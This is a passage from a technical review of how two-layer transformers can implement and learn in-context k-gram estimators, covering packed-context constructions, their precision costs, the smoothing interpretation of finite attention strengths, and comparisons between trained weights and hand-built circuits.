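The first k positions have fewer than k tokens before them, so the head encodes only the tokens available. Normalisation can then give a short context the same vector as a longer one. Let k = 4, and suppose a sequence begins with A B. Position 3 stores 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. The context A B A B has weights of 30/40 for A and 10/40 for B, which is the same vector. If the sequence later ends in A B A B, position 3 counts as a match even though only A B precedes it.

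Both papers prevent this with a flag, an extra number that is larger at positions with a full window. The flag is the average of $3^h$ under the packing head's attention weights. The papers give its value for a full window as $3^{k+1}/5$, but the correct value is $\tfrac34(3^k+1)$, which is 7.5 instead of 5.4 for k = 2. The proofs only require this value to be larger than the flag of any shorter window, which it is.

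The second attention layer adds κ times the product of the two flags to each score. This product is about 3,800 for k = 4, far larger than the cosine differences the head must detect. A much smaller flag would work as well and require less numerical precision.

The variant with normalised queries and keys has no flag. *What One Cannot, Two Can* accepts the false matches there because their number stays fixed while the number of true matches grows with the sequence. A start token with its own coordinate would remove them, because every short window contains that token and the final context doesn't once the sequence is longer than k. An all-zero start token, which was enough for the k-head circuit, fails here because normalisation cancels the effect of the missing weight.

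### Scores that grow exponentially with k

The nearest wrong context gets closer to a match as k increases. Consider a context made only of A's and one that differs from it in the newest token alone. Multiplied by Z, their packed vectors are (Z, 0) and (Z − 1, 1), and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{Z-1}{\sqrt{(Z-1)^2+1}} \;\approx\; 1-\frac{1}{2(Z-1)^2}.$$

No two different contexts are closer than this. Let a and b be two different packed vectors multiplied by Z, so that the entries of each are whole numbers that add up to Z. Then a − b has a positive part and a negative part, each of length at least 1. Since a has no negative entries, the part of a − b perpendicular to a also has length at least 1. The angle θ between the vectors therefore satisfies sin θ ≥ 1/‖b‖, and by symmetry sin θ ≥ 1/‖a‖. Unless the vectors are perpendicular, at least one of the two contexts contains more than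 one distinct token, and the greatest length its vector can have is $\sqrt{(Z-1)^2+1}$.

The next table gives the gap to 1 and the κ that limits the leak to 1% when one of 1,000 positions matches and the rest hold the nearest wrong context.

| k | Largest wrong cosine | Gap to 1 | κ for a 1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 224 |
| 3 | 0.9965 | 0.0035 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 0.99967 | 0.00033 | 35,000 |
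| 8 | 0.99999995 | 0.00000005 | 250 million |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 15 from k = 2 to k = 3, by about 10 at the next step, and by close to 9 at each step after that. For large k it is about $2\cdot 9^{-k}$, so κ has to grow like $9^k$. The k-head circuit needs only β = 11.5 for the same leak at every k.

Lemma C.1 of Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with these figures. It gives a lower bound of $3^{-k}$ on the distance between two different normalised packed contexts. The smallest actual distances are 0.320, 0.083 and 0.026 for k = 2, 3 and 4, against bounds of 0.111, 0.037 and 0.012. For large k, the bound is half the smallest actual distance. The gap in the cosine is half the square of the distance, so when the distance shrinks threefold with each extra token, the gap shrinks ninefold.

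Both papers say that Ω(log T + k) bits per parameter are enough for an error of O(1/T). This is compatible with exponentially large scores because the number of digits in a number grows with its logarithm, so multiplying κ by 9 adds about 3.2 bits. Rajaraman and colleagues justify the Ω(log T + k) figure by saying that no weight exceeds exp(k), which is true only up to a constant in the exponent. They also say that their proof doesn't bound the rounding error, and the later paper repeats the figure without a calculation.

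Common floating-point formats lack the required precision even at small k. The largest cosine for a wrong context rounds to 1 at k = 4 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, at k = 5 in the standard 16-bit format, and at k = 9 in the 32-bit format. From that k onward, no κ can separate the wrong context from the correct one.

Powers of 2 would also identify every context, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them in their proof sketch before switching to 3 in the proof. Using powers of 2 would reduce κ from 35,000 to about 4,500 at k = 4, but the MLP of Theorem 3 would lose its safety margin because the oldest token would have only just over half the weight.

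No choice of weights avoids exponential growth. With a two-token vocabulary, there are $2^k$ contexts to place as directions within a quarter circle, so some pair must be at most $\tfrac{\pi}{2}/(2^k-1)$ radians apart. The gap between their cosine and 1 falls by a factor of at least about four for each token added to the context. A larger fixed number of coordinates slows this decline but can't stop it.

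More MLP layers could avoid the large scores by unpacking the context. After a layer isolates and subtracts the oldest token, multiplying the remainder by 3 brings the next-oldest token above the same threshold. After k such steps, every token is in its own slot, and the matching head of the k-head circuit works with its usual β. This requires a width that grows with k and about k stacked MLPs, and each MLP triples any error left by the first attention layer.

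### Newest token first

The tripling weights also determine which mismatches matter most. For k = 4 and a context of four A's, changing the oldest token lowers the cosine by 0.57, while changing the newest lowers it by 0.00033. Unless κ is in the thousands, a mismatch in the newest token barely changes the head's attention.

The same ranking applies when the full context has never occurred. In the first table, the best substitute for A B is A A, which shares the older token, and B B ranks last. In text and many other sources, the more recent token usually predicts the next token better. The k-head circuit can favour the more recent token. The 2026 construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, which still has k copying heads, gives each distance r its own matching strength $\beta_r$.

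The three-layer circuit and Theorem 2 work equally well if the weights are reversed, so that the newest token has weight $3^{k-1}/Z$ and the oldest has $1/Z$. The MLP of Theorem 3 works less well, because the oldest token is then the hardest to isolate.

With reversed weights, however, that MLP is unnecessary. Let the query be

$$q = 3^{k-1}e_{t_T} + \frac{Z}{3}\mathbf v_T.$$

This is Z times the reversed packed form of the last k tokens, plus one third of the one-hot vector of $t_{T-k}$, the token just outside the context. The unwanted third is too small to make another context win. Let a be the correct context multiplied by Z, b any other, and c the distance between them after normalisation. With normalised keys, the correct context outscores the other by at least

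$$\frac{\|a\|c^2}{2} - \frac{c}{3} = c\left(\frac{\|a\|c}{2}-\frac13\right).$$

The first term is the advantage without the unwanted token, and the second is the most that token can reduce it. The distance c is at least sin θ, which is at least 1/‖a‖, so the bracket is at least 1/6 and the correct context always has a positive advantage.

Two attention layers with one head each can therefore represent the in-context k-gram estimator for any k without an MLP, provided the second layer normalises its keys. The stream has the same three slots as the order-1 circuit, for the current token, the packed context and the output. Each slot also has a coordinate for the start token, so the width is 3S + 3. However, κ must be up to about three times larger, or roughly 100,000 for a 1% leak at k = 4.

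Layer normalisation is enough for the task without the ReLU, although *What One Cannot, Two Can* correctly describes both as critical to its own construction. The paper's theorem and the version given here show only that suitable weights exist. The paper's separate result on training covers order 1.

### What packing saves

The next table compares the designs for order k. The last column gives the multiplier on the matching score for a 1% leak with k = 4 and 1,000 positions. The last row is the reversed version described above.

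| Design | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Width | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per earlier token | 2 | k, then 1 | (k+2)S + k + 1 | 11.5 |
| Doubling window | ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ + 1 | 1 | up to 2k(S+1) + S | 11.5 |
| Packed, three layers | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | 35,000 |
| Packed, two heads | 2 | 2, then 1 | 6S + 3 | 35,000 |
| Packed, with MLP | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | 35,000 |
| Packed, newest token heaviest | 2 | 1 | 3S + 3 | 100,000 |

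Packing makes the width independent of k, but at low orders the published version is wider than the k-head circuit. With three tokens and k = 2, its width is 21, compared with 15 for the k-head circuit. The published version becomes narrower only at k = 4, by two coordinates. If the k-head circuit uses scalar position biases, which reduce its width to (k+2)S, it is still narrower at k = 4. If the packed version has to double its stream for the negative copies, it is narrower for every vocabulary only when k is at least 10.

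The paper's own comparison of parameter counts for five constructions makes the saving look much larger. With three tokens, 1,000 positions and k = 4, its formulas give 27,678 parameters for the three-layer circuit and 25,032 for the new one, compared with the 30 million already mentioned for Nichani and colleagues. Their count is higher because their construction uses one-hot positions and handles a more general task.

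The rows for order 1 aren't directly comparable either, because the count for Edelman and colleagues corresponds to S × 3S matrices, while the last two rows count full square matrices.

The table leaves out the most relevant alternative, the k-head circuit of Rajaraman and colleagues, which uses relative positions and solves the same task. The paper counts the parameters of its own construction by giving each head three full square matrices and each token and position one full-width vector. By the same count, the k-head circuit has 23,389 parameters at k = 3, 31,004 at k = 4 and 80,184 at k = 8. The packed construction has 25,032 at all three orders, so it is slightly larger at k = 3, smaller at k = 4 and much smaller at k = 8.

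Most of the two-layer circuit's 25,032 parameters do nothing, because 21,000 of them belong to position vectors for 1,000 distances and the circuit needs nonzero vectors only for distances up to k. Without the position vectors, the three-layer circuit has 6,678 parameters and the two-layer circuit has 4,032, so removing a layer reduces the count by about 40%, compared with 10% when the position vectors are included. A parameter count also doesn't reflect the precision each parameter needs, which increases with k in the packed circuit.

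## What the circuit computes when its weights are finite

Exact counting is often a poor predictor, although the previous sections treated attention on non-matching positions as an error to remove with β. Under the independent prior with α = 1 and five tokens, if a context has occurred twice before, the next token is one that has never followed it 48% of the time. The in-context k-gram estimator gives that token a probability of zero. D'Angelo and colleagues show that at finite β the k-head circuit instead computes a smoothed estimate, much like those devised decades ago for n-gram language models.

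### How partial matches enter the estimate

In their version, each distance r has its own matching strength $\beta_r$. Once the copying heads are sharp, the score from the last position T to an earlier position j is

$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,\mathbb{1}[t_{j-r} = t_{T-r+1}].$$

The softmax gives position j a weight proportional to $e^{s_j}$, and the head averages the one-hot tokens with these weights. The output for token m is therefore

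$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}\,\mathbb{1}[t_j = m]}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}}.$$

This is their Proposition 3.1 for a sequence without a start token. The sums begin at k + 1 because a strongly negative position bias in layer 2 excludes the first k positions, whose slots are incomplete.

If all the strengths equal β, a position with q matching tokens adds $e^{q\beta}$ to the total for its own token, so a position with no match still adds 1. The matches don't have to be consecutive, so at k = 3, a position that shares the newest and oldest tokens of the context but not the middle one adds $e^{2\beta}$, as much as a position that shares only the newest two.

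The sequence A B A C A B A ends in B A, so at k = 2 the weights are as follows.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | A |
| Two tokens before it | A B | B A | A C | C A | A B |
| Matches with B A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | $e^{2\beta}$ | 1 | $e^{\beta}$ | 1 |

The unnormalized weights are $e^{2\beta}$ for C, $e^{\beta}$ for B and 3 for A. At β = 1, the probabilities are about 0.56 for C, 0.21 for B and 0.23 for A. At β = 3, they are about 0.95 for C, 0.05 for B and 0.01 for A. In the hard-attention limit, the probability of C is 1.

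### A mixture of shorter contexts

The same output can be rewritten as a mixture of estimates from contexts of different lengths. Let $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. A position with q matches has weight $(1+\gamma)^q$, which expands into one term $\gamma^{|R|}$ for every subset R of its matching slots. Let $K_R$ be the number of positions that match in all the slots of R, whatever happens in the others, and let $K_R(m)$ count those that hold token m. Adding up the terms over all positions gives

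$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{R} \gamma^{|R|} K_R(m)}{\sum_{R} \gamma^{|R|} K_R},$$

where R runs over all subsets of the k slots. D'Angelo and colleagues reach this formula by inclusion–exclusion, but expanding the power is enough.

The empty subset contributes single-token frequencies, and the full set contributes the k-gram counts. The subsets of size i together have a share of the mixture proportional to $\gamma^i K_i$, where $K_i$ is the sum of $K_R$ over those subsets. In the example, $K_0 = 5$, $K_1 = 3$ and $K_2 = 1$.

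| β | Share of order 0 | Share of order 1 | Share of order 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These shares change with the sequence even though β is fixed. A context that has occurred often has a large $K_k$, so its counts dominate. If a context has never occurred, $K_k$ is zero and only shorter contexts contribute to the prediction.

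Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by $\gamma^k$ leaves the k-gram counts plus a contribution from partial matches, which acts as a pseudo-count. At β = 1, the pseudo-counts in the example are about 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.5 for C. The circuit therefore comes fairly close to add-1 smoothing, which would add 1 to each count and predict 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

That choice of β is not arbitrary. D'Angelo and colleagues look for the β at which the average pseudo-count is α, and arrive at

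$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\left(1 + \frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k} - 1}\right).$$

For the example, this gives 0.99. The derivation replaces random counts with their means and, above order 1, assumes all contexts are equally common, which the authors call a coarse approximation.

For a vocabulary of five tokens, α = 1 and k = 2, the formula gives β = 2.0 at a sequence length of 64 and β = 4.4 at 1,024, both well below what near-exact counting requires. β has to grow with sequence length because full and partial matches accumulate at the same rate. If β stays fixed, partial matches keep a constant share of the weight, and the estimate doesn't converge to the true transition probabilities.

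### Pseudo-counts from the start token

When the rows are independent, partial matches are a poor source of pseudo-counts because they give more weight to tokens that are common in the sequence. A start token can supply the right pseudo-counts directly.

The start token described for the basic construction scored below every match, so it affected only predictions without one. D'Angelo and colleagues use the same uniform vector, with 1/S in every coordinate, but let its score κ compete with the matches. (This κ is unrelated to the multiplier on the cosine in the packed circuit.) The start token adds $e^\kappa/S$ to the total for every token:

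$$p(m) = \frac{e^\kappa/S + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}\,\mathbb{1}[t_j = m]}{e^\kappa + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

A full match has weight $e^{k\beta}$. For the start token to add α full matches to every token, $e^\kappa/S$ must equal $\alpha e^{k\beta}$, which means

$$\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha S).$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{k\beta}$ leaves α for the start token, 1 for each full match and at most $e^{-\beta}$ for every other position. As β goes to infinity, the terms for those other positions go to zero and the output converges to the add-α prediction.

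In the example, C has followed B A once and S = 3, so α = 1 gives a probability of 1/2 for C and 1/4 each for A and B. At β = 3, with κ set by the same rule, the output is already close to these values, with 0.49 for C, 0.25 for A and 0.26 for B.

The hand-written circuit thus produces the Bayes-optimal prediction for independent rows without an MLP. The start token is included in the softmax, so its share of the attention, $\alpha S/(N_u+\alpha S)$, falls as matches accumulate. With a vocabulary of five tokens, $\alpha = 1$ and two full matches, the start token should still receive 5/7 of the attention.

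The same κ and β work at many lengths, provided β is large enough to suppress partial matches at the longest. The difference between κ and kβ matters more than either value alone, because an error of 0.1 in that difference changes the effective α by about 10%.

The published weights set κ with a position bias at the exact distance from position T back to the start token, and they exclude the incomplete positions in the same way, so they implement the formula only at the last position of sequences of one fixed length. A flag coordinate in the start token would remove this restriction. If the copying heads also copy the flag, layer 2 can detect the start token and the first k positions after it in a sequence of any length.

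Since κ and β are weights, α is fixed once training ends. Lepage and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30-state chains drawn with α = 0.1 and tested them on chains drawn with other values of α. Their models with learned embeddings did very well near 0.1 and much worse as α grew, while the error of an estimator given the correct α stayed roughly level. A pseudo-count stored in the weights would produce this pattern, although they did not look for one.

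### How far the classical comparisons go

D'Angelo and colleagues compare the circuit to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes n-gram estimates of several orders. In its recursive form, the smoothed estimate for a context h is

$$P(m \mid h) = \lambda_h\,\hat p(m \mid h) + (1-\lambda_h)\,P(m \mid h'),$$

where h′ is h without its oldest token. They identify two differences: the classical weights are the same for every sequence, and the classical method uses only contiguous contexts.

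The first difference applies only to the simplest version of the method. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) explains that the usual practice is to group contexts by how often they occurred and fit a separate λ for each group on held-out text. Common contexts then rely more on their own counts, as they do in the circuit. Each group's λ can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas in the circuit a single β determines how the shares depend on the counts.

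The second difference begins at k = 2, where the order-1 part of the mixture includes positions that share only the older token. At k = 1 there is nothing to skip, and the circuit computes

$$p(m) = \frac{N_u(m) + a f(m)}{N_u + a}, \qquad a = \frac{T-1}{e^\beta-1},$$

where f(m) is the frequency of token m from position 2 onwards. This is close to a formula that Chen and Goodman, in a shorter 1996 version of their study, credit to MacKay and Peto. It adds a extra observations to the counts and distributes them like the lower-order estimate. In that formula a is a constant, while in the circuit it grows with T unless β grows too.

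The methods also differ in their lowest-order distribution. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing can use the uniform distribution, which gives every token some probability. Without a start token, the circuit uses the token frequencies of the context, so a token that hasn't appeared from position k + 1 onwards gets zero probability at every β. The circuit's expected log loss is therefore infinite unless the loss function adds a small constant inside the logarithm.

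The comparison with Katz back-off is looser. D'Angelo and colleagues describe Katz's method as predicting from the longest context that has already occurred, and present the circuit at finite β as a soft version of that rule. As Chen and Goodman define it, Katz's method also lowers the counts of rare continuations that have followed a context and gives the difference to those that haven't, in proportion to the lower-order estimate. In the example, C has followed B A once, so Katz's method would reduce C's count and divide the difference between A and B, whereas the circuit in the hard-attention limit gives C a probability of 1.

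If the full context is new, both methods fall back, but they can use different evidence. With equal strengths, the circuit in the hard-attention limit uses the positions with the most matches, while Katz uses the longest suffix that has occurred. At finite β, the circuit gives weight to new continuations but also adds lower-order evidence to those that have already occurred, so it interpolates rather than backs off.

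Chen and Goodman's best method was a variant of Kneser–Ney smoothing, and adjusting β cannot make the circuit reproduce it. The lower-order estimate in Kneser–Ney counts how many different words come before a given word, instead of how often that word occurs. "Francisco" may be common in a text but almost always follows "San", so it is an unlikely continuation of any other word. In the circuit, every occurrence of "Francisco" adds weight to it, even when the preceding word doesn't match. The start token provides additive smoothing, which is optimal for independent rows but performed poorly on English text in the 1996 comparison.

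*In-Context Language Learning* (2024), by Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, gave earlier evidence that transformers smooth their counts. It found that smoothed n-gram models approximate transformers' predictions well on regular languages presented in context. D'Angelo and colleagues explain explicitly how one attention head can do the smoothing.

### What trained models do under two priors

The experiments use order-2 chains over five tokens. Under the independent prior, α is 1. Under the hierarchical prior, the order-2 rows scatter around order-1 rows, which in turn scatter around a base distribution shared by all contexts. The concentration parameter, which controls how closely each distribution follows its parent, is 5 at both levels.

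They compared three kinds of model:

- The fixed construction has the hand-written weights, with only the matching strengths left to train or set by formula.
- The trained disentangled transformer has the same architecture, but training adjusts all its attention and output weights.
- The standard transformer has two layers, a width of 64, learned token embeddings, learned relative position biases, layer normalisation and an MLP.

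Training ran for a million steps with 32 sequences per step, and the loss covered only the prediction after the last token. When there was a start token, its embedding was fixed at the uniform vector from the construction, but the models still had to learn how much attention to give it.

The curves show the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's prediction. For independent rows without a start token, the construction with β = 100 behaves like exact counting and has a high divergence on short sequences. With β set by the formula above, the construction comes close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, and so do the trained transformers. With a start token, even the construction with β = 100 is nearly optimal, as are the trained models.

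Under the hierarchical prior, all three kinds of model perform about equally well, and clearly better than add-α smoothing at every fixed α tested. The construction has only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The trained models could adjust other weights too, but this gave them no visible advantage, which is the best evidence that soft matching accounts for their performance.

The hierarchical experiment doesn't show that the models are near the optimum. As Feder and Urbanke point out, it compares them with count-based baselines and not with the full Bayesian predictor. Comparing the models with a numerical approximation of that predictor could show how much they could still improve.

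Feder and Urbanke's experiments show that falling back on token frequencies can make predictions worse. They used Markov chains over 64 tokens, with every row of the transition matrix a distorted version of one base distribution, and looked at predictions made when the current token had just appeared for the first time. At the strongest distortion, after 64 tokens, a predictor based on token counts lost 0.211 bits relative to the Bayesian predictor. An eight-layer transformer lost 0.012 bits, with an uncertainty of about the same size. An order-1 matching head can provide only token frequencies in this situation, so the transformer must have extracted more from the other transitions.

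D'Angelo and colleagues also examined attention from the last position. When the rows are independent and there is no start token, the trained model spreads its attention over full and partial matches. With a start token, it attends to the full matches and the start token. Under the hierarchical prior, where partial matches are informative, all three kinds of model still attend to them somewhat, even with a start token. The models thus use each kind of smoothing where it improves prediction under the prior.

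In layer 1, one head copies the previous token and the other copies the token before that. In layer 2, the trained disentangled model recovers the construction's shifted matrix, in which two blocks one step off the diagonal are close to multiples of the identity. The standard transformer shows the same attention patterns, but its learned embeddings don't keep tokens in separate slots, so such blocks aren't visible.

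The disentangled model trained without a start token on independent rows began with a pair of sharp copying heads in layer 1. Training could have changed these heads, so their survival shows that they are useful, but not that training would produce them in a model that started without them. The plots of weights and attention each come from a single converged model, and those for independent rows use only one 64-token sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models and natural text to future work.

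Symmetry between tokens partly explains the identity blocks. Renaming the tokens doesn't change the probability of a training sequence under either prior. If renaming also leaves the initial weights unchanged, as it does when they are all zero, then gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the expected loss preserves that property. Each block of the layer-2 matrix must then be a multiple of the identity plus a matrix whose entries are all equal. With one-hot tokens, the second matrix adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't affect the softmax, so the head can only test whether tokens are equal. The argument assumes that layer 1 copies correctly throughout training. It also allows comparisons between any two slots, so it doesn't explain why the shifted comparisons dominate or determine their strengths.

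### The extra weight on the most recent token

Under the hierarchical prior, training makes $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so a position that shares only the most recent token gets more weight than one that shares only the older token. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the prior, in which contexts with the same most recent token have a common parent.

Let q be the probability, averaged over the prior, that two independent draws from the base distribution give the same token. Before any tokens are observed, if two contexts share their most recent token, their next tokens agree with probability $q + (1-q)/6$ at a concentration of 5. If they share only the older token, the probability is q, the same as if they shared neither.

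The circuit needs a positive $\beta_2$ to rank full matches above positions that share only the most recent token. But each score adds the contributions of the two tokens, so the same $\beta_2$ also gives positions that share only the older token $e^{\beta_2}$ times the weight of a complete mismatch. A large $\beta_1$ makes this extra weight negligible when the most recent token has occurred before, but not when it is new.

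D'Angelo and colleagues present their explanation as an interpretation and do not prove that $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ is optimal. They leave open which parameters minimise the expected loss under either prior. For independent rows with a start token, however, the answer follows from their own limit, which equals the Bayes-optimal predictor. Partial matches disturb the prediction at every finite β, so the best parameters lie at infinity, with κ − kβ held at ln(αS). The optimum remains unknown for independent rows without a start token, where the formula for β is only an approximation, and for the hierarchical prior, where there is no formula.

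## How trained weights compare with the constructions

D'Angelo and colleagues recognised the construction's identity blocks in a trained disentangled transformer, but could recognise only its attention patterns in a standard transformer. Among other studies of trained networks, some compare predictions, some compare attention, and a few compare the weights themselves.

### Predictions, attention and weights

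Predictions are weak evidence about which circuit a model has learned, because different circuits can make the same predictions. In the hard-attention limit, the K-composition and Q-composition circuits for order 1 give the same output and therefore have the same loss. They can be distinguished by their first-layer attention, which goes to the previous token in the K-composition circuit and to earlier copies of the current token in the Q-composition circuit.

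Attention patterns show which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them. Edelman and colleagues also warn that the second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output, so its pattern can change drastically during training while the second layer's own weights barely change.

Comparing weights avoids both problems, but many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, rotating the residual stream, refactoring a head's query and key matrices, or swapping two heads in a layer need not change any output. A fair comparison must therefore use quantities that these changes do not affect.

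The proof by Nichani and colleagues that disentangled and ordinary attention-only transformers are equivalent supplies such quantities. Put the embeddings of all tokens and all positions side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z_0$. If layer 1 has one head, every vector in the stream after that layer is a weighted sum of the columns of

$$Z_1 = (Z_0,\ \ W_O W_V Z_0),$$

where the second half holds the same tokens and positions as the head writes them. With layer 2's query and key matrices, the product

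$$Z_1^\top W_Q^\top W_K Z_1$$

then lists the contribution to the score from every pair of items, such as a current token in the query and a copied token in the key. Rotating the stream changes $Z_1$ and the weights but not this product. (One line of the printed proof has the value matrix where the key matrix belongs, but the worked example after it is correct.)

Even this table is not unique, because βI and βI plus a matrix whose entries are all equal give the same attention.

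*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reading to an ordinary trained transformer. The next table gives the strongest comparison from each study.

| Study | Order 1 | Higher orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | weights, both layers | weights, layer 1 |
| Muşat and colleagues | weights, both layers | none |
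| Edelman and colleagues | attention, both layers | predictions, order 2 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | attention, layer 1 | attention in layer 1 for orders 2 and 3, predictions up to order 8 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | attention, both layers | attention, both layers, orders 2 and 3 |

### Trained weights at order 1

The trained weights that most closely match a construction are those of Nichani and colleagues' disentangled transformers, which have one head per layer. They trained these models on sequences of 20 positions with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, starting with every weight at zero. At these sizes, the two attention matrices and the output matrix have 5,700 entries in total. For a Markov chain, the construction needs only 38 nonzero entries: 18 to link positions to their parents, 10 to compare tokens in layer 2, and 10 to read out the answer.

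After training, three blocks are large and all other entries remain small. The large block in layer 1 compares positions with positions and takes the form of the causal graph. The one in layer 2 compares the query's current token with the token that layer 1 copied to the key. The one in the output matrix reads the token that layer 2 copied. Nichani and colleagues describe the last two blocks as converging to the identity. For the layer-2 block, this presumably means a multiple of the identity, because a β of 1 would give a match only 2.7 times the weight of a mismatch.

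The main illustration uses input–output pairs, but the same three blocks appear for a Markov chain and a random graph. Only the contents of the position block change between tasks, so the trained weights encode each task's dependency pattern rather than a general rule of attending one step back.

Which token blocks grow is more informative than their identity shape, which the symmetry between tokens already explains. Layer 2 could compare the query's current or copied token with the key's current or copied token. Training produces the one of these four comparisons that the construction uses.

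The trained heads are also softer than the hard-attention limit. On 20 random graphs with three tokens and 20 positions, the first layer gave a position's true parent 83.7% of its attention on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between graphs. If the other scores in an attention row are equal, that corresponds to a λ of about 3.8 at the tenth position. The construction still works with this much leakage. If the other 16.3% is spread evenly over the three tokens, the layer-2 score gap between a match and a mismatch shrinks from β to 0.837β, and increasing β by about a fifth restores it.

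Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with fixed random embeddings in 30 dimensions and an MLP between the attention layers. Its first-layer attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, again followed the causal graph. But on a random graph, positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, whereas in the construction they spread their attention evenly. This may be because attending to the first token also copies its position embedding, which later layers could use as a sign that there is no parent. We can't tell from the average attention pattern whether they do.

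### What attention patterns and losses add

Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with a width of 16 on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The construction fits in this width, since it needs only 9 for a three-token vocabulary. By the end of training, each position in the first layer attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the last position attends to the tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token. Ten runs with different random seeds all followed the same course, although the sudden fall in loss came at different times.

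Their models also come close to the Bayes-optimal loss, even though they end in a softmax, which would distort the construction's probabilities. Edelman and colleagues note that a linear readout, which multiplies the probabilities by one constant and adds another, can still get close to that loss in practice.

A calculation for two tokens shows how small the cost is. Let the true probability p of the first token be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the readout multiply both probabilities by 2.5. The network then predicts

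$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.5(2p-1)}}$$

instead of p. The average extra loss is about 0.005 nats per token, compared with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. A loss curve would hardly reveal the difference, so with so few tokens a near-optimal loss says little about how a network turns its counts into probabilities.

### An ordinary transformer read through its own embeddings

In a standard transformer, learned embeddings can point in any direction, so the raw weight matrices look like noise even if they contain the circuit. Muşat and colleagues trained a standard transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. The input is a list of item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and the task is to predict that item's label. There are 32 tokens and 32 positions.

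They trace every vector that can appear in the stream back to a token or a position. The starting embeddings give 64 directions. The first head writes its own version of each, and the second head writes its own versions of all 128, which brings the total to 256. The query and key matrices of each layer, expressed in these directions, give the attention scores for any input. The resulting tables describe the network completely, even if the stream is too narrow to keep all 256 directions independent.

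In each table, one block stands out, and a single line of entries dominates it:

- In layer 1, the position-by-position block has large entries just off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it. The task strictly needs this only at labels, where the preceding token is the item.
- In layer 2, the block that compares the query's current token with the token copied by the first head has a large diagonal.
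- In the output layer, the large diagonal connects each token copied by the second head with the same token in the prediction.

These are the three parts of the order-1 construction, and they appear in the weights of a network that nobody had simplified to make them visible. The tables also contain smaller entries away from these lines, which Muşat and colleagues attribute partly to random initialisation and stochastic gradient descent.

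Their task does not test whether this noise matters for counting. Each query has one correct label, so the second head only has to find the right position. In a Markov chain, it also has to give every match equal weight. Unequal entries along the diagonal in layer 2 wouldn't affect this, because all matches for a given current token use the same entry. But noise in the block that compares the query with the key's own token would make the weights unequal, because that token is the successor being counted. If the noise raises the score of B by 0.5 relative to C, each occurrence of B counts 1.65 times as much as one of C.

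Muşat and colleagues then tested whether the three parts are sufficient. They simplified the network to a disentangled one without value matrices and replaced tokens with random vectors of D numbers, drawn afresh for each sequence. Each item's position vector is also random, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped. The network has 28D² weights. They prove that if training starts from zero, follows the expected loss, and uses data that look the same after any rotation, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. Each number multiplies an identity matrix or the matrix that swaps the two halves.

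In experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the trained weights had the predicted structure, and three of the 19 numbers ended up larger than the rest. One makes each label attend to its item, one matches the query with the copied item, and one outputs the label found there. When Muşat and colleagues retrained the network and let only these three change, the loss followed almost the same curve but fell slightly earlier.

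This is better evidence than a picture of the final weights, because it shows that the circuit can form and solve the task without the other 16 numbers. But it applies to the simplified network. The corresponding test in the standard network would be to delete everything outside the three lines and measure how much the loss rises.

### Why layer 1 looks back an odd number of tokens

During training, shortly before the matching head forms, the first layer in Edelman and colleagues' models attends more to tokens at odd distances (one, three or five steps back) than to those at even distances. The construction attends only to the token one step back. Edelman and colleagues derive the same bias in a simplified linear model and relate it to the eigenvalues of the transition matrix.

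A small example shows where it comes from. Code two tokens as +1 and −1, and let the chain repeat its current token with probability a and switch with probability 1 − a. Two tokens that are d steps apart then have an average product of $\rho^d$, where ρ = 2a − 1. Suppose layer 1 copies the token d steps back, so that layer 2 compares the current token with the one d steps before each candidate position j. For a position far from the end, the average agreement between this circuit's vote and the actual next token is

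$$\mathbb{E}[x_{T+1}x_T]\;\mathbb{E}[x_j x_{j-d}] = \rho\cdot\rho^{d} = \rho^{d+1}.$$

If a is uniform between 0 and 1, ρ is uniform between −1 and 1. At even distances, the average is zero because chains that tend to repeat cancel those that tend to switch. At odd distances d, the exponent is even and the average is 1/(d+2), which gives 1/3 at distance 1, 1/5 at distance 3 and 1/7 at distance 5.

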